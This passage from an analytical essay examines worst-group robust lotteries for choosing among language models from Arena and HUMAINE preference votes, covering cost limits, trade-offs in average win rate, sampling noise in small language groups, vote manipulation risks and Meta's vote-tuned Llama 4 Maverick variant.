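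*Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) proves a stronger result for ordinary maximal lotteries. About $\pi/(8\varepsilon^2)$ candidates are enough, no matter how many are running, where $\varepsilon$ is now a share of votes. For the same 5 points, that is about 157 candidates, again far more than 23. The proof also assumes that each voter ranks all the candidates, but an Arena vote compares only two models.

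Small sets are common even without such a theorem, as in the simulated elections mentioned earlier. In *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, Brandl, Brandt and Stricker simulated elections with 21 alternatives and 501 voters. They found that an average of 2.87 alternatives received weight, and they expect real elections to produce even less mixing.

For the pure worst-group rule, the linear program provides a better explanation. It always has an optimal solution that gives weight to no more models than there are binding inequalities, which are the combinations of opponent and group where the lottery's margin is lowest. For such a solution to mix ten models, at least ten combinations would have to tie for the lowest margin. If only a few opponents are hard to beat, and each in only one or two languages, a few models are enough.

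### Budgets and other limits

If model $i$ costs $c_i$ per million tokens and the average cost may not exceed $C$, the program needs only one more inequality:

$$\sum_i c_i\, p_i \le C .$$

In the three-model example, suppose A costs $3, B and C cost $1 each, and the budget is $2. A can then have at most half the weight. The best worst-group lottery is half A and half B, and the guarantee falls from 40% to 35%.

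At the input prices that Khalaf and colleagues list, the four-model lottery on the Arena votes costs about $1.61 per million input tokens on average. Claude Opus 4, at $15, accounts for about $1.00 of that despite having only 6.7% of the weight. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, the choice of the maximal lottery, costs $1.25. Moving 2.4 percentage points of weight from Opus 4 to DeepSeek R1 would lower the mix to that price, although the program might have a better solution at that price. These prices exclude output tokens. For example, Opus 4 has the same listed price with and without extended thinking, even though thinking adds output that customers pay for.

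A budget can produce a mix even when groups don't disagree. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inequality in a system that predicts which model will do best on a given prompt. The system maximizes the win rate against a fixed set of opponents. If the best model fits the budget, it receives every such prompt. Otherwise the system divides the prompts between models, and two are always enough, such as an expensive one and a cheap one. Price may likewise explain some of the mixing in a robust lottery with a tight budget.

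Other averages work the same way. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) notes that a mix's rate of refusals, harmful replies or errors is exactly the weighted average of its models' rates, so a limit on any of these is also a linear inequality. A company can also cap the share of answers that take longer than, say, two seconds. Each added limit lowers the guarantee or leaves it unchanged, and several together may rule out every lottery.

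The analyst can also limit the loss in overall win rate directly. Requiring a guarantee of at least 47% under the reference weights adds one inequality per opponent. In the 70/30 example, the best worst-group guarantee under this limit is 27.5%, from a mix of 75% A and 25% C. Adjusting the radius to reach the same 47% gives $\rho = 0.31$ and a mix of 90% A and 10% B, which guarantees only 26% in the worst-served group. Adding C lowers the overall win rate less than adding the same share of B, because C loses to A by 62 to 38 overall and B loses by 80 to 20. An analyst who knows how much overall win rate they are willing to give up can therefore get a better worst-group guarantee by setting that limit and keeping the radius at 1.

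## What the guarantee costs in average win rate

An analyst who sets no limit on the overall loss can still work out how large that loss could be. Let $W_k(p,a)$ be the win rate of lottery $p$ against opponent $a$ in group $k$, and let $w_k$ be the weight of the group. The overall win rate against $a$ is the weighted average of the group win rates, and each of those is at least $g_k(p)$, the win rate that $p$ guarantees in the group. The overall guarantee $G(p)$ therefore satisfies

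$$G(p) = \min_a \sum_k w_k W_k(p,a) \;\ge\; \sum_k w_k\, g_k(p) \;\ge\; \min_k g_k(p).$$

The overall guarantee is never lower than the worst-group guarantee. A maximal lottery guarantees 50% overall, so choosing $p$ instead lowers the overall guarantee by at most the average of the groups' shortfalls from 50%, which is never more than the worst-served group's shortfall.

In the running example, the mix of two-thirds A and one-third B gives up as much average win rate as these limits allow. It guarantees 40% both in each group and overall, because A is its hardest opponent among both English and Spanish votes. When the groups have different hardest opponents, the overall guarantee is usually higher than the group guarantees. For example, an even mix of A and C guarantees 35% in each group, but it would guarantee 50% overall if the groups had equal weight, because A beats it only among English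 votes and C only among Spanish votes.

The pure worst-group rule always guarantees at least $1/(2K)$ with $K$ groups, so its overall cost is at most

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right),$$

or 25 points for two groups and 37.5 for four. If no contest in any of four groups is more lopsided than 60 to 40, the limit falls to 7.5 points.

A tiny group can bring the cost close to the 25-point limit. Suppose 99% of voters all prefer X to Y and the other 1% all prefer Y. The worst-group rule chooses an even mix, which guarantees 25% in each group and 25.5% overall. The maximal lottery chooses X alone, which guarantees 50% overall but 0% in the small group. A maximal lottery guarantees a group a win rate above 0% only if the group has more than half the weight. English, with 71% of the Arena votes, is guaranteed 29%.

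*Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) measures such losses as a share of the best achievable result. By that measure, the worst-group rule reduces the overall guarantee by at most half with two groups, and by at most a fraction $1 - 1/K$ with $K$ groups. The paper proves that its own fairness constraint can lose almost all of the best achievable result in a single round of selections. That constraint enforces equality between groups, and making the better-served group worse off is one way to meet it. The worst-group rule allows inequality, so it never has to lower one group's win rate unless that helps to raise the lowest one.

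### When protection is cheap

If one model loses to no other in any group, the worst-group rule can choose it without lowering the win rate guaranteed on pooled votes. Protecting the worst-off group can also leave that guarantee unchanged when groups disagree. Suppose 90% of one group prefers X to Y, and 90% of a second group of equal size prefers Y to X. X and Y tie on pooled votes, so every mix of them guarantees 50% overall. Moving from X alone to an even mix raises the worst-group guarantee from 10% to 30%.

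In general, let a majority with weight $\alpha$ prefer X by a margin of $c$, let the minority prefer Y by a margin of $d$, and let X win overall. Every point of worst-group guarantee that the rule gains by moving weight from X to Y then costs

$$\frac{\alpha c}{d} - (1-\alpha)$$

points of overall guarantee. The table applies this to several combinations. Each arrow leads from X alone to the worst-group lottery.

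| Majority's weight | Majority, X against Y | Minority, Y against X | Worst-group guarantee | Overall guarantee | Overall points lost per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80–20 | 80–20 | 20% → 35% | 50% → 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 80–20 | 80–20 | 20% → 35% | 50% → 44% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 80–20 | 80–20 | 20% → 35% | 50% → 38% | 0.8 |
| 90% | 60–40 | 90–10 | 10% → 42% | 50% → 46% | 0.13 |
| 70% | 90–10 | 60–40 | 40% → 42% | 50% → 45% | 2.5 |

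When both groups have equally strong preferences, each point added to the guarantee lowers the overall win rate by less than one point, though the loss grows with the size of the majority. The last two rows show that strength of preference can matter more than size. Protecting a 10% minority with a strong preference lowers the overall win rate only slightly when the majority's preference is weak. In the last row, the majority cares much more than the minority, and the rule gives up 5 points overall to raise the lowest guarantee by 2. Few people would accept that exchange if they saw it in advance, but the pure worst-group rule makes it because it gives no weight to the overall win rate.

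### Why the first gains are the cheapest

An analyst who wants only part of the protection can mix a maximal lottery with the worst-group lottery. If the mix uses them equally, its win rate against each opponent is the average of theirs. Its lowest win rate is then at least the average of their lowest win rates, both overall and in each group. The curve of the highest possible overall guarantee against the worst-group guarantee is therefore concave, so each further point guaranteed to the worst-served group lowers the overall guarantee by at least as much as the one before.

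In the three-model example, with weights of 70% for English and 30% for Spanish, the curve has two straight parts. It starts with A alone, which has a win rate of 50% overall and 20% in the worst-served group. Replacing half of A with C raises the worst-group guarantee by 15 points and lowers the overall win rate by 6. Moving from that mix to two-thirds A and one-third B raises the guarantee by only 5 more points and lowers the overall win rate by another 4, so the overall loss per point of guarantee doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 points.

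As with the earlier 47% limit, adjusting the radius guarantees the worst-served group a lower win rate than is possible with the same overall guarantee. At ρ = 0.4, the robust lottery guarantees 45% overall and 30% in the worst-served group, while the best lottery with the same overall guarantee would reach 32.5% in its worst-served group.

### The same lotteries under another average

The reduction in average win rate is different when "average" means the mean win rate over opponents, which determines a Bradley–Terry ranking. For a lottery, the table below shows the average of each model's mean win rate against the other two, weighted by the lottery's probability of choosing that model.

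| Lottery | Radius | Guaranteed in English | Guaranteed in Spanish | Guaranteed overall | Mean overall | Mean in Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 to 0.2 | 50% | 20% | 50% | 71% | 50% |
| 83.3% A, 16.7% B | 0.4 | 45% | 30% | 45% | 67.5% | 50% |
| Half A, half C | none | 35% | 35% | 44% | 50% | 50% |
| Two-thirds A, one-third B | 0.7 to 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 64% | 50% |

The worst-group lottery lowers the overall mean win rate from 71% to 64%. Among English-speaking voters, it falls from 80% to 70%. Among Spanish-speaking voters, it stays at 50%, because their votes form an even cycle and every lottery therefore has the same mean. A worst-group rule that used mean win rates would therefore keep only A.

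Whether there is a problem to solve thus depends on the measure. The mean is useful for judging how a model does against a typical rival on the list. But it doesn't show that four in five Spanish-speaking voters prefer C to A, which matters if they can use C instead. The mean also reverses the ranking of the remedies. Replacing half of A with C gave the best trade-off when measured by guarantees, but it lowers the mean by 21 points, because C loses heavily to both rivals among the English-speaking majority. Anyone who uses leaderboard scores to estimate what is lost with a robust lottery will therefore get a different answer from someone who uses guarantees, and may find no benefit.

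### Experiments on four datasets

Khalaf and colleagues tested robust lotteries on Arena, HUMAINE, Search Arena and Open LLM, the collection of standard tests with right and wrong answers.

| Dataset | Groups | Votes or test comparisons in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Prompt language | English 26,172; Polish 4,842; Russian 3,530; Chinese 2,565 |
| HUMAINE | Ethnic group | White 14,266; Black 4,134; Asian 3,359; Mixed 1,392 |
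| HUMAINE | Political affiliation | Democrat 3,740; Labour 3,594; Republican 2,998; Independent 2,826 |
| Search Arena | Prompt language | English 12,849; Russian 2,604; Chinese 1,150; German 637 |
| Search Arena | Purpose of the prompt | Factual lookup 4,269; information synthesis 3,931; recommendation 2,441; analysis 2,348 |
| Open LLM | Test | About 227,000 for MMLU, 100,000 for ARC, 48,000 for MedMCQA, 41,000 for WinoGrande and 19,000 for CommonsenseQA |

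For each radius, they computed a lottery from 80% of the votes and measured its win rates on the other 20%. They repeated this on 200 random resamples of the data and averaged the results. Across the leaderboards, a larger radius raised the win rate of the worst-served group on the held-out votes, "with a modest decrease for the best-performing groups".

These results appear as curves, without a table of win rates, but the charts' scales give some idea of the sizes involved. The scale runs from 30% to 44% for held-out Arena votes, from 30% to 47.5% for ethnic groups in HUMAINE, and from 38% to 46% for political groups. The narrower range for politics suggests that the maximal lottery left less room to raise the worst group's win rate there, although the smallest political group also has twice as many votes as the smallest ethnic group, and so less random error.

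The mixes also changed from one resample to the next. At a radius of 0, Gemini 2.5 Pro had most, but not all, of the average weight in the Arena lotteries, so some resamples must have produced a different pooled result. At larger radii, much of the additional weight went to Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's o3.

### What the Arena mix gains and loses

Khalaf and colleagues give exact win rates for two Arena lotteries. The maximal lottery is Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. The pure worst-group lottery mixes Gemini 2.5 Pro with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick Exp and a small share of Claude Opus 4. Each win rate is the lottery's lowest against any of the 23 models.

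| Prompt language | Share of votes | Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | Four-model mix | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71% | 48.70% | 45.24% | −3.46 |
| Polish | 13% | 47.83% | 43.92% | −3.91 |
| Russian | 10% | 28.57% | 43.92% | +15.35 |
| Chinese | 7% | 33.33% | 43.92% | +10.59 |

The worst-group guarantee rises from 28.6% to 43.9%. They do not print the overall guarantee of the mix, but the inequality above limits how low it can be:

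$$0.705 \times 45.24\% + 0.295 \times 43.92\% \approx 44.9\%.$$

The mix therefore lowers the overall win rate by at most 5.1 percentage points, or about one point for every three that the worst-served group gains. The actual drop may be smaller, since the languages probably do not all have the same hardest opponent. If it were the full 5.1 points, some model would beat the mix by about 55 to 45, a lead of 36 points on Arena's scale. For comparison, the first and twentieth models on the leaderboard were about 56 points apart in the analysis by Hays and colleagues.

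This limit hardly depends on the share of English. According to LMArena (2025), slightly more than half of the votes on its redesigned site were in English, counting one vote per conversation. The 71% is higher because the analysis covers only four languages. With 55% English, the mix's overall guarantee would still be at least 44.6%, because the mix does almost equally well in all four languages. Voters who write in other languages could fare worse, and neither figure includes them.

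The guarantee falls in English and Polish, which together have 84% of the votes. It falls slightly more in Polish than in English, so the largest group is not the only one that loses. The rule protects whichever group has the lowest guarantee, regardless of its size, and Gemini 2.5 Pro alone already did well in Polish. The maximal lottery computed from Polish votes alone puts all its weight on o3, which gets no weight in the four-model mix.

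The lotteries for the other languages help to explain the choice. In English, Gemini 2.5 Pro has 75% of the weight, o4 Mini 20% and DeepSeek R1 5%. The Russian lottery spreads its weight over seven models, led by DeepSeek R1 with 31%, and gives Gemini 2.5 Pro less than 3%. Moving weight from Gemini to DeepSeek R1 therefore helps most in Russian, where the maximal lottery did worst. The Russian result may be unreliable, however, because 28.57% is 2/7 rounded to two decimal places and could reflect a handful of votes.

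Khalaf and colleagues also computed both kinds of lottery for a range of budgets. At the same expected price, the robust lotteries had a substantially higher worst-group guarantee. The four-model mix costs about $1.61 per million input tokens, so a budget above that cannot improve its guarantee. A smaller budget need not reduce it much. Removing Claude Opus 4 and scaling up the weights of the other three models lowers the price to $0.65. Because Opus 4 had only 6.7% of the weight, the worst-group guarantee is still at least 39.9%, even if Opus 4 won every comparison in the mix's hardest contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone costs nearly twice as much as the three-model mix and guarantees 28.6%.

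### Why part of the cost may disappear on new votes

A maximal lottery always guarantees an overall win rate of at least 50% on the votes that produced it. On new votes, the guarantee will usually be lower. Khalaf and colleagues found that on Arena, the overall win rate was about 6 points lower on held-out votes than on training votes at a radius of 0, but about 2 points lower at a radius of 1. The gap also shrank on the other datasets.

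If a maximal lottery's 50% guarantee falls by 6 points on held-out votes, it drops to about 44%. The worst-group mix guarantees at least 44.9% on the full data, so a 2-point fall leaves it at about 42.9% or more. The mix therefore trails the lottery by up to about 5 points on the original votes, but by at most about 1 point on held-out votes. This estimate is rough because it combines a figure for all the votes with rounded gaps from the 80% samples, but it suggests that much of the lottery's advantage on the original votes would not carry over to users.

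One reason is the winner's curse. As *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) explains, the model with the highest observed score tends to owe its place partly to luck, so its score overstates its true performance. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when an analyst picks the best-scoring of several candidates. If the candidates have no measurement error in common, it is

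$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa .$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa$ is the number of standard deviations by which the top score typically exceeds the mean. For 23 normally distributed scores, $\kappa$ is about 1.9. If mean win rates had a standard deviation of 5 points and 80% of their variance were real, the winner's score would be about 2 points too high. The formula applies to picking one model by one score, so it does not predict the gap for a lottery. However, searching for a lottery that no opponent beats also selects for lucky results.

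A robust lottery with a large radius depends less on any one lucky result because it has to do well in several groups at once and usually spreads its weight over several models, whose errors partly cancel. Khalaf and colleagues interpret the smaller gap as a sign that robustness makes the mixture more stable.

However, the held-out votes are also noisy, and this alone could produce much of the gap. A fifth of the Arena votes is about 7,400, or 29 for each pair of models, so the standard error of a single win rate is about 9 points. Suppose a model is tied with two rivals and far ahead of the rest. Its true guarantee is 50%, but its lowest win rate in the test votes will be about 44% on average, because chance can lower the minimum but cannot raise it above 50%. For a mix with the four-model lottery's weights, the win rate against an outside opponent has only about 55% as much random error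 as a single model's, so the measured guarantee falls less. The gap would then shrink at larger radii even if the two lotteries were equally good at predicting new votes.

The true overall loss in win rate on Arena is therefore probably between 1 and 5 points. A better test would use some of the votes to find each lottery's hardest opponent and other votes to measure the win rate against that opponent, so that unlucky results that affected the choice of opponent would not also lower the measured win rate.

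The estimated benefit has similar errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 28.6% in Russian is the lowest of 22 uncertain win rates, so it is probably too low. The 43.9% for the mix is the highest worst-group guarantee a program could find on the same votes, so it is probably too high. On new votes, some of the 15-point gain will disappear, along with some of the loss in average win rate.

A random split of votes is also an easier test than a new set of users. LMArena reports that about 30% of votes come from the second or later round of a conversation, where the same person is usually voting on the same topic. Unless the split keeps each conversation together, some held-out votes come from people whose other votes helped to choose the lottery. The gap for users with no training votes could be wider than the 6 points at a radius of 0 and the 2 points at a radius of 1.

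## How far the guarantee holds with real votes and real groups

The worst-group guarantee on Arena is the lowest of 92 win rates, one for each opponent in each language, and many of them come from very few votes. Chinese has about 10 votes per pair, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 points, compared with 5 points in English.

### Why the smallest group looks worst served

Errors of this size partly cancel in an average but not in a minimum, because an unlucky result against one rival can set the minimum and a lucky result against another can't offset it. If a model does equally well against all 22 rivals, its lowest measured win rate will typically be about 1.9 standard errors too low. Standard errors are larger for groups with fewer votes, so those groups appear worse served.

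Suppose a model wins 58% of comparisons against each of its 22 rivals in all four languages, so the languages agree completely. Its true guarantee is 50% in each language, because its hardest opponent is itself, against which it wins half the time. The table shows the expected lowest win rate for such a model in the Arena votes, next to the figures that Khalaf and colleagues report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The expected values assume that votes are independent and spread evenly over the pairs.

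| Prompt language | Votes per pair | Lowest win rate expected from chance | Lowest win rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 103 | 48% | 48.7% |
| Polish | 19 | 36% | 47.8% |
| Russian | 14 | 33% | 28.6% |
| Chinese | 10 | 28% | 33.3% |

Only the Polish figure is far from what chance would produce, and Gemini does better than expected there. The 20-point gap between the two minimums is not good evidence that Russian-language voters like Gemini less than English-language voters do, though they may.

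Even the English figure, a win rate of 48.70%, may depend on a close count. It matches 56 wins in 115 votes, and there were 115 English votes on Gemini 2.5 Pro against o4 Mini, with the majority favouring o4 Mini. If the figure comes from this pair, the count was 59 to 56, and two voters switching sides would have reversed the result.

Noise also affects which models get weight. Suppose 55% of English-language voters and 55% of Chinese-language voters prefer X to Y, so X alone is best for both groups. In a sample of ten Chinese votes, Y gets a majority 26% of the time. If Y wins by 6 to 4, the smoothed Chinese margin is 1/6 in favour of Y, while the English margin is about 0.1 in favour of X. Each group's favourite gets weight in proportion to that group's margin, so the worst-group lottery gives 37.5% to X and 62.5% to Y, the model both groups like less. The true guarantee falls from 50%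 to 46.9%.

The loss is small here because the contest is close and there are only two models. With more models to choose from, luck inflates the best result more. Each of the 23 models appears in about 223 Chinese comparisons, so if all were equally good, the luckiest would look about 6 points better than it is.

The regret theorem of Khalaf and colleagues does not cover these errors, because it treats the group matrices as exact. As a rough calculation, suppose someone tested the four-model mix on a new set of Chinese votes of the same size. The mix's win rate against an outside opponent would have a standard error of about 9 points, even after the errors of the four models partly cancel. Being 95% confident about all 92 win rates at once would mean allowing for an error of about 28 points in Chinese, so a measured guarantee of 43.9% would support a claim of only about 16%.

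### Smoothing, partial pooling and confidence sets

The smoothing in the Arena analysis does little about this, lowering the Chinese standard error only from 16 points to 13. Stronger smoothing would help more, but it would hurt the groups the rule is meant to protect. Five extra wins for each model would halve the Chinese margins and shrink the English ones by only 9%. Groups with small margins have less influence on a worst-group lottery, so the result would move back toward the majority's choice.

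Partial pooling, as in HUMAINE, pulls a small group's results toward those of everyone else instead of toward a tie. A simple version for a single pair counts the pooled win rate as some number of extra votes. In the three-model example with 70% English weight, A wins 62% of the pooled votes against C and 20% of the Spanish ones. If there were only 10 Spanish votes on the pair, and the pooled rate counted as 30 more, the Spanish estimate would be

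$$\frac{10 \times 0.20 + 30 \times 0.62}{40} = 51.5\%.$$

The disagreement would disappear from the matrix, and the worst-group lottery would always pick A. With 1,000 Spanish votes, the estimate would be 21% and the disagreement would remain. Partial pooling therefore protects a distinctive group only once that group has enough votes.

Petrova and colleagues use the data to determine how much to pool, but they start by assuming that demographic differences are small. At the average scale in their prior, changing the voter's age band typically shifts the win rate between two evenly matched models by about 3 points. Enough votes can override this assumption. Their model also gives each language model one score per group, so it cannot represent a cycle like the one in the Spanish votes.

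On pooled Arena votes, ruling out cycles may reduce agreement with the votes only slightly. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons*, measured how well rankings of 46 models agree with the votes, averaged over pairs. A Bradley–Terry ranking reached 62.6%. Siding with the majority in every pair separately would give 63.7%, but this may be impossible for any ranking. They did not make the same comparison within single languages.

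A third approach makes the lottery robust to uncertainty about the margins. The analyst puts a confidence interval around each margin and maximizes the guarantee under the least favourable values. The program remains linear, because the analyst only has to subtract half the interval's width from each margin, except a model's margin against itself. If the intervals are wide enough to hold jointly, the guarantee accounts for sampling error. It can also be very low, because enlarging the set of possible matrices can never raise it.

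With confidence intervals, the group with the least data has the most influence. In a language with no votes, every margin could be −1. The best lottery is then an equal mix of all 23 models, which guarantees 1/46, or 2.2%. Smoothing instead sets every margin in that language to zero, so any lottery appears to guarantee 50% there and the language has no influence on the choice. Both results come from the lack of votes, and learning what the language's speakers prefer would require collecting more.

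### How many votes a claim about one group needs

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues provide a way to estimate the number. Their test works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and, before each vote, bets that a particular model will win it. If that model is the worse one, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the test declares the model the winner if the stake gets that high. A second series of bets does the same for the other model. Because the error limit holds whenever the test stops, an analyst can check the stake after every vote.

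In general, the stake must reach $1/\alpha$ for an error rate of $\alpha$. If the better model's true win rate is $r$, the prompts are a random sample and the bets have the ideal size, the expected number of votes is roughly

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{r\ln(2r) + (1-r)\ln\big(2(1-r)\big)}.$$

The denominator is the average growth in the logarithm of the stake per vote. The formula leaves out a constant, so the true number is somewhat higher. At a 5% error rate per pair, it gives:

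| True win rate | Votes for one pair | Votes for all 253 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 3,900 |
| 70% | 36 | 9,200 |
| 60% | 149 | 38,000 |
| 55% | 598 | 151,000 |

The Chinese data have 10 votes per pair, fewer than even the first row requires. Finding the winner of every 60–40 contest in one language would take about as many votes as the whole Arena analysis has for all four languages.

A claim about one model needs fewer pairs but more certainty about each. Showing that a model beats all 22 rivals in a group, with a 5% chance of any error, requires an error rate of 0.05/22 for each test. If the true win rates are all 60%, that takes about 300 votes per rival, or 6,650 in total. This is roughly thirty times the number of Chinese votes that an average model has. HUMAINE paid participants £9 an hour, and a task with one comparison took a median of 15 minutes. At that rate, paying participants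 for the votes would cost about £15,000 for one model in one group.

Choosing prompts carefully reduces the number of votes needed only slightly. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had a language model predict which prompts would separate two models most clearly, and this took fewer votes than random prompts in 57% to 59% of trials, depending on the dataset. They also got a full ranking from about 7% to 22% of the votes, but that larger saving also relies on a sorting algorithm that skips most pairs. If A beats B and B beats C, the algorithm may never compare A with C. This is unsafe for a worst-group guarantee because A loses to C in the Spanish votes.

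The tests also need enough votes to finish. The methods identified the right winner 85% to 87% of the time in a dataset where every pair had fewer than 100 votes, and 92% to 95% of the time on Arena votes, where the researchers kept only pairs with at least 200.

A lottery requires even more votes, because its weights depend on the size of each margin as well as its direction. Getting the standard error down to 3 percentage points takes 278 votes per pair, or about 70,000 per language. An analyst could reduce that number by choosing a lottery first, then collecting votes only on its models and only from the group that appears worst served.

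### Which groups the guarantee covers

Collecting more votes would not settle whether the groups are the right ones. On Arena, prompt language has to serve as a proxy for who the voter is. A programmer in Warsaw who asks for code in English counts in the English group. The Chinese group may include people in Taipei, Chengdu and London who have little in common beyond a written language. A guarantee for the Polish group therefore covers prompts in Polish, but not those that Polish speakers write in English.

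The four political groups in the HUMAINE experiment come from two countries, so a difference between Labour and Republican voters could reflect nationality as well as politics. HUMAINE also recruited British Conservatives, Liberal Democrats, Greens, Reform UK supporters and Hispanic Americans as separate groups, but the experiment does not include these groups, so none of them has its own guarantee. The experiments also leave out age, the characteristic with the best evidence of disagreement.

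A guarantee for a group is an average over its members, and a subgroup can do much worse. Suppose a lottery wins a share $g$ of a group's votes against some opponent, and a subgroup casts a share $s$ of those votes. If everyone else in the group always votes for the lottery, its win rate in the subgroup is only

$$\frac{g - (1-s)}{s},$$

or zero if this is negative. With the mix's 43.9%, a subgroup that casts 80% of the votes has a guarantee of 30%. One that casts 56% or less has none. Older Russian-speaking voters could lose every comparison without lowering the published figure, as long as younger ones won enough.

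Splitting a group reveals such differences, but the worst-group guarantee can then only fall or stay the same, because a group's win rate is an average of its subgroups' win rates and at least one subgroup's rate is no higher than that average. The measured guarantee also falls through noise alone. For the model that wins 58% against everyone, if the Chinese votes are split at random into two halves with about five votes per pair in each, the lowest win rate across both halves drops from about 28% to 11%.

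HUMAINE has too few comparisons for most combinations of age, ethnicity and politics. An analyst can instead protect overlapping groups by adding one set of inequalities for age bands and another for ethnic groups. These broader groups have larger samples, but people who are, for example, both older and Hispanic get no separate guarantee.

The choice of labels thus directly affects the lottery. The pure worst-group rule treats every label the same, whatever its size, so someone who wants a particular model in the mix could look for a label whose few voters happen to favour it. Choosing the groups before seeing the votes would prevent this.

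### How few votes can change the result

Pooled rankings can also depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the first-ranked model. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they approximated how much each vote affects the score gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the Bradley–Terry model. Refitting confirms every change they report, but the search could miss a smaller set.

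On an older Chatbot Arena release, removing 2 of 57,477 votes (0.003%) moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview into first place. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five. On MT-bench, a set of 80 prepared questions with expert judges, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%). Huang and colleagues suggest that expert judges and careful questions explain the difference. MT-bench also has only six models, and they find that wide score gaps make a ranking harder to change.

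The two leaders were versions of the same model with nearly equal scores, so a user would lose very little if the wrong one ranked first. Deliberately removing the two most damaging votes is also different from random sampling error. Guaranteed win rates on pooled votes are steadier than ranks, because removing two of the several hundred votes on a pair barely changes its win rate.

In a small group, a few votes can change the win rates themselves. Suppose English-language voters prefer X to Y by 60 votes to 40, and ten Chinese votes split evenly. X loses in neither group, so the worst-group lottery gives it all the weight. If someone then adds 15 Chinese votes for Y, the Chinese count becomes 20 to 5 in Y's favor, and the lottery, with smoothing, gives Y about 74% of the weight. If the analyst pooled the two languages, X would still win with 52% of the votes. Making the English result equally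 lopsided in Y's favor would take more than 200 extra votes. For scale, 15 votes is 0.04% of the total in the Arena analysis.

With 23 models, the attacker would have to repeat this against several strong rivals, but it would still take far fewer votes than an attack on the pooled ranking. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which a few hundred false votes out of 1.7 million changed the top of the Chatbot Arena ranking, and evidence that attackers can work out which model wrote an answer even when the site hides the model's name. Limiting votes per visitor would make a campaign of hundreds of votes harder, but might not stop one that needs only fifteen. The attacker also doesn't need to belong to the group, since anyone can paste in a prompt in Chinese. False demographic details are harder to use on a platform that recruits and pays its participants.

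### A model tuned to win votes

Developers can influence votes without cheating, by training a model to give the kind of answers that voters like. The four-model mix on Arena includes an example, the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 27.4% of the weight. Khalaf and colleagues call it Llama 4 Maverick in their text, but their chart lists it as "Llama 4 Maverick Exp". The standard Llama 4 Maverick is a separate entry among the 23 models and has no weight in the mix.

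Meta submitted the experimental version to the leaderboard around the release of Llama 4 in April 2025. After users raised questions, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and a statement. In the statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena described the model as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also changed its policies and added the version that Meta had released for download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers in the published comparisons were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

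The downloadable version did much worse. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that it placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said of the Llama 4 benchmarks that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

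Meta also had many chances to find a version that voters liked. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of Chatbot Arena, counted 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before the release, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Developers did not have to publish the results of these tests. The theorem on weaker copies does not protect against this kind of selection, because it assumes exact margins, and a developer can test many variants and submit only the one with the best score. If 27 variants were equally good, the best measured score would be about two standard errors too high.

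The experimental model's place in the mix is defensible. The votes in the analysis date from April 17 to July 25, 2025, after LMArena's statement, and people who did not know which model they were reading still chose its answers. If the aim is to give each language group answers it prefers, a model trained for that purpose is a reasonable candidate. The rule also gives developers a reason to improve their models for languages that others neglect. But votes on short conversations may reward length and a friendly tone over accuracy, and a worst-group rule cannot correct for this. Protecting the worst-served group does not help if every group is drawn to the same superficial features.

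The experimental model's 27.4% weight may also be partly due to chance, because the errors in Russian and Chinese are large. The maximal lottery gives that model zero weight, so the 27.4% depends entirely on how the analysis treats the separate languages.

Meta released a different model from the experimental version in the mix, which is a practical problem for a company that wants to use it. If the company substituted the released version, the mix's win rate against an opponent would fall by 2.7 points for every 10 points by which the released version does worse against that opponent. A better solution is to remove the experimental model from the list and solve the program again. The new mix would have one fewer model to draw on but also one fewer opponent to face, so the guarantee could rise or fall.

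## Other ways to serve groups that disagree

The worst-group rule makes one choice for everyone, so that choice is a compromise. A service that can identify which group a request comes from has less need to compromise.

### A separate choice for each group

A service can see the language of a prompt before choosing a model to answer it. In the three-model example, it could send every English prompt to A and draw at random among A, B and C for Spanish prompts. Each group would then get its own maximal lottery and a guarantee of 50%, compared with 40% under the worst-group lottery. The same is possible on Arena, where the maximal lottery for each language guarantees 50% on the votes used to compute it, compared with about 44% to 45% for the four-model mix of Khalaf and colleagues.

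Routing can also win more than half of all votes against each individual model. Suppose 90% of one group prefers X to Y, and 90% of a second group of equal size prefers Y to X. A service that gives each group its favourite ties with X in the first group and wins 90% of votes against it in the second, which averages to 70%. It wins 70% against Y for the same reason, and only a rival that also routes can limit it to 50%.

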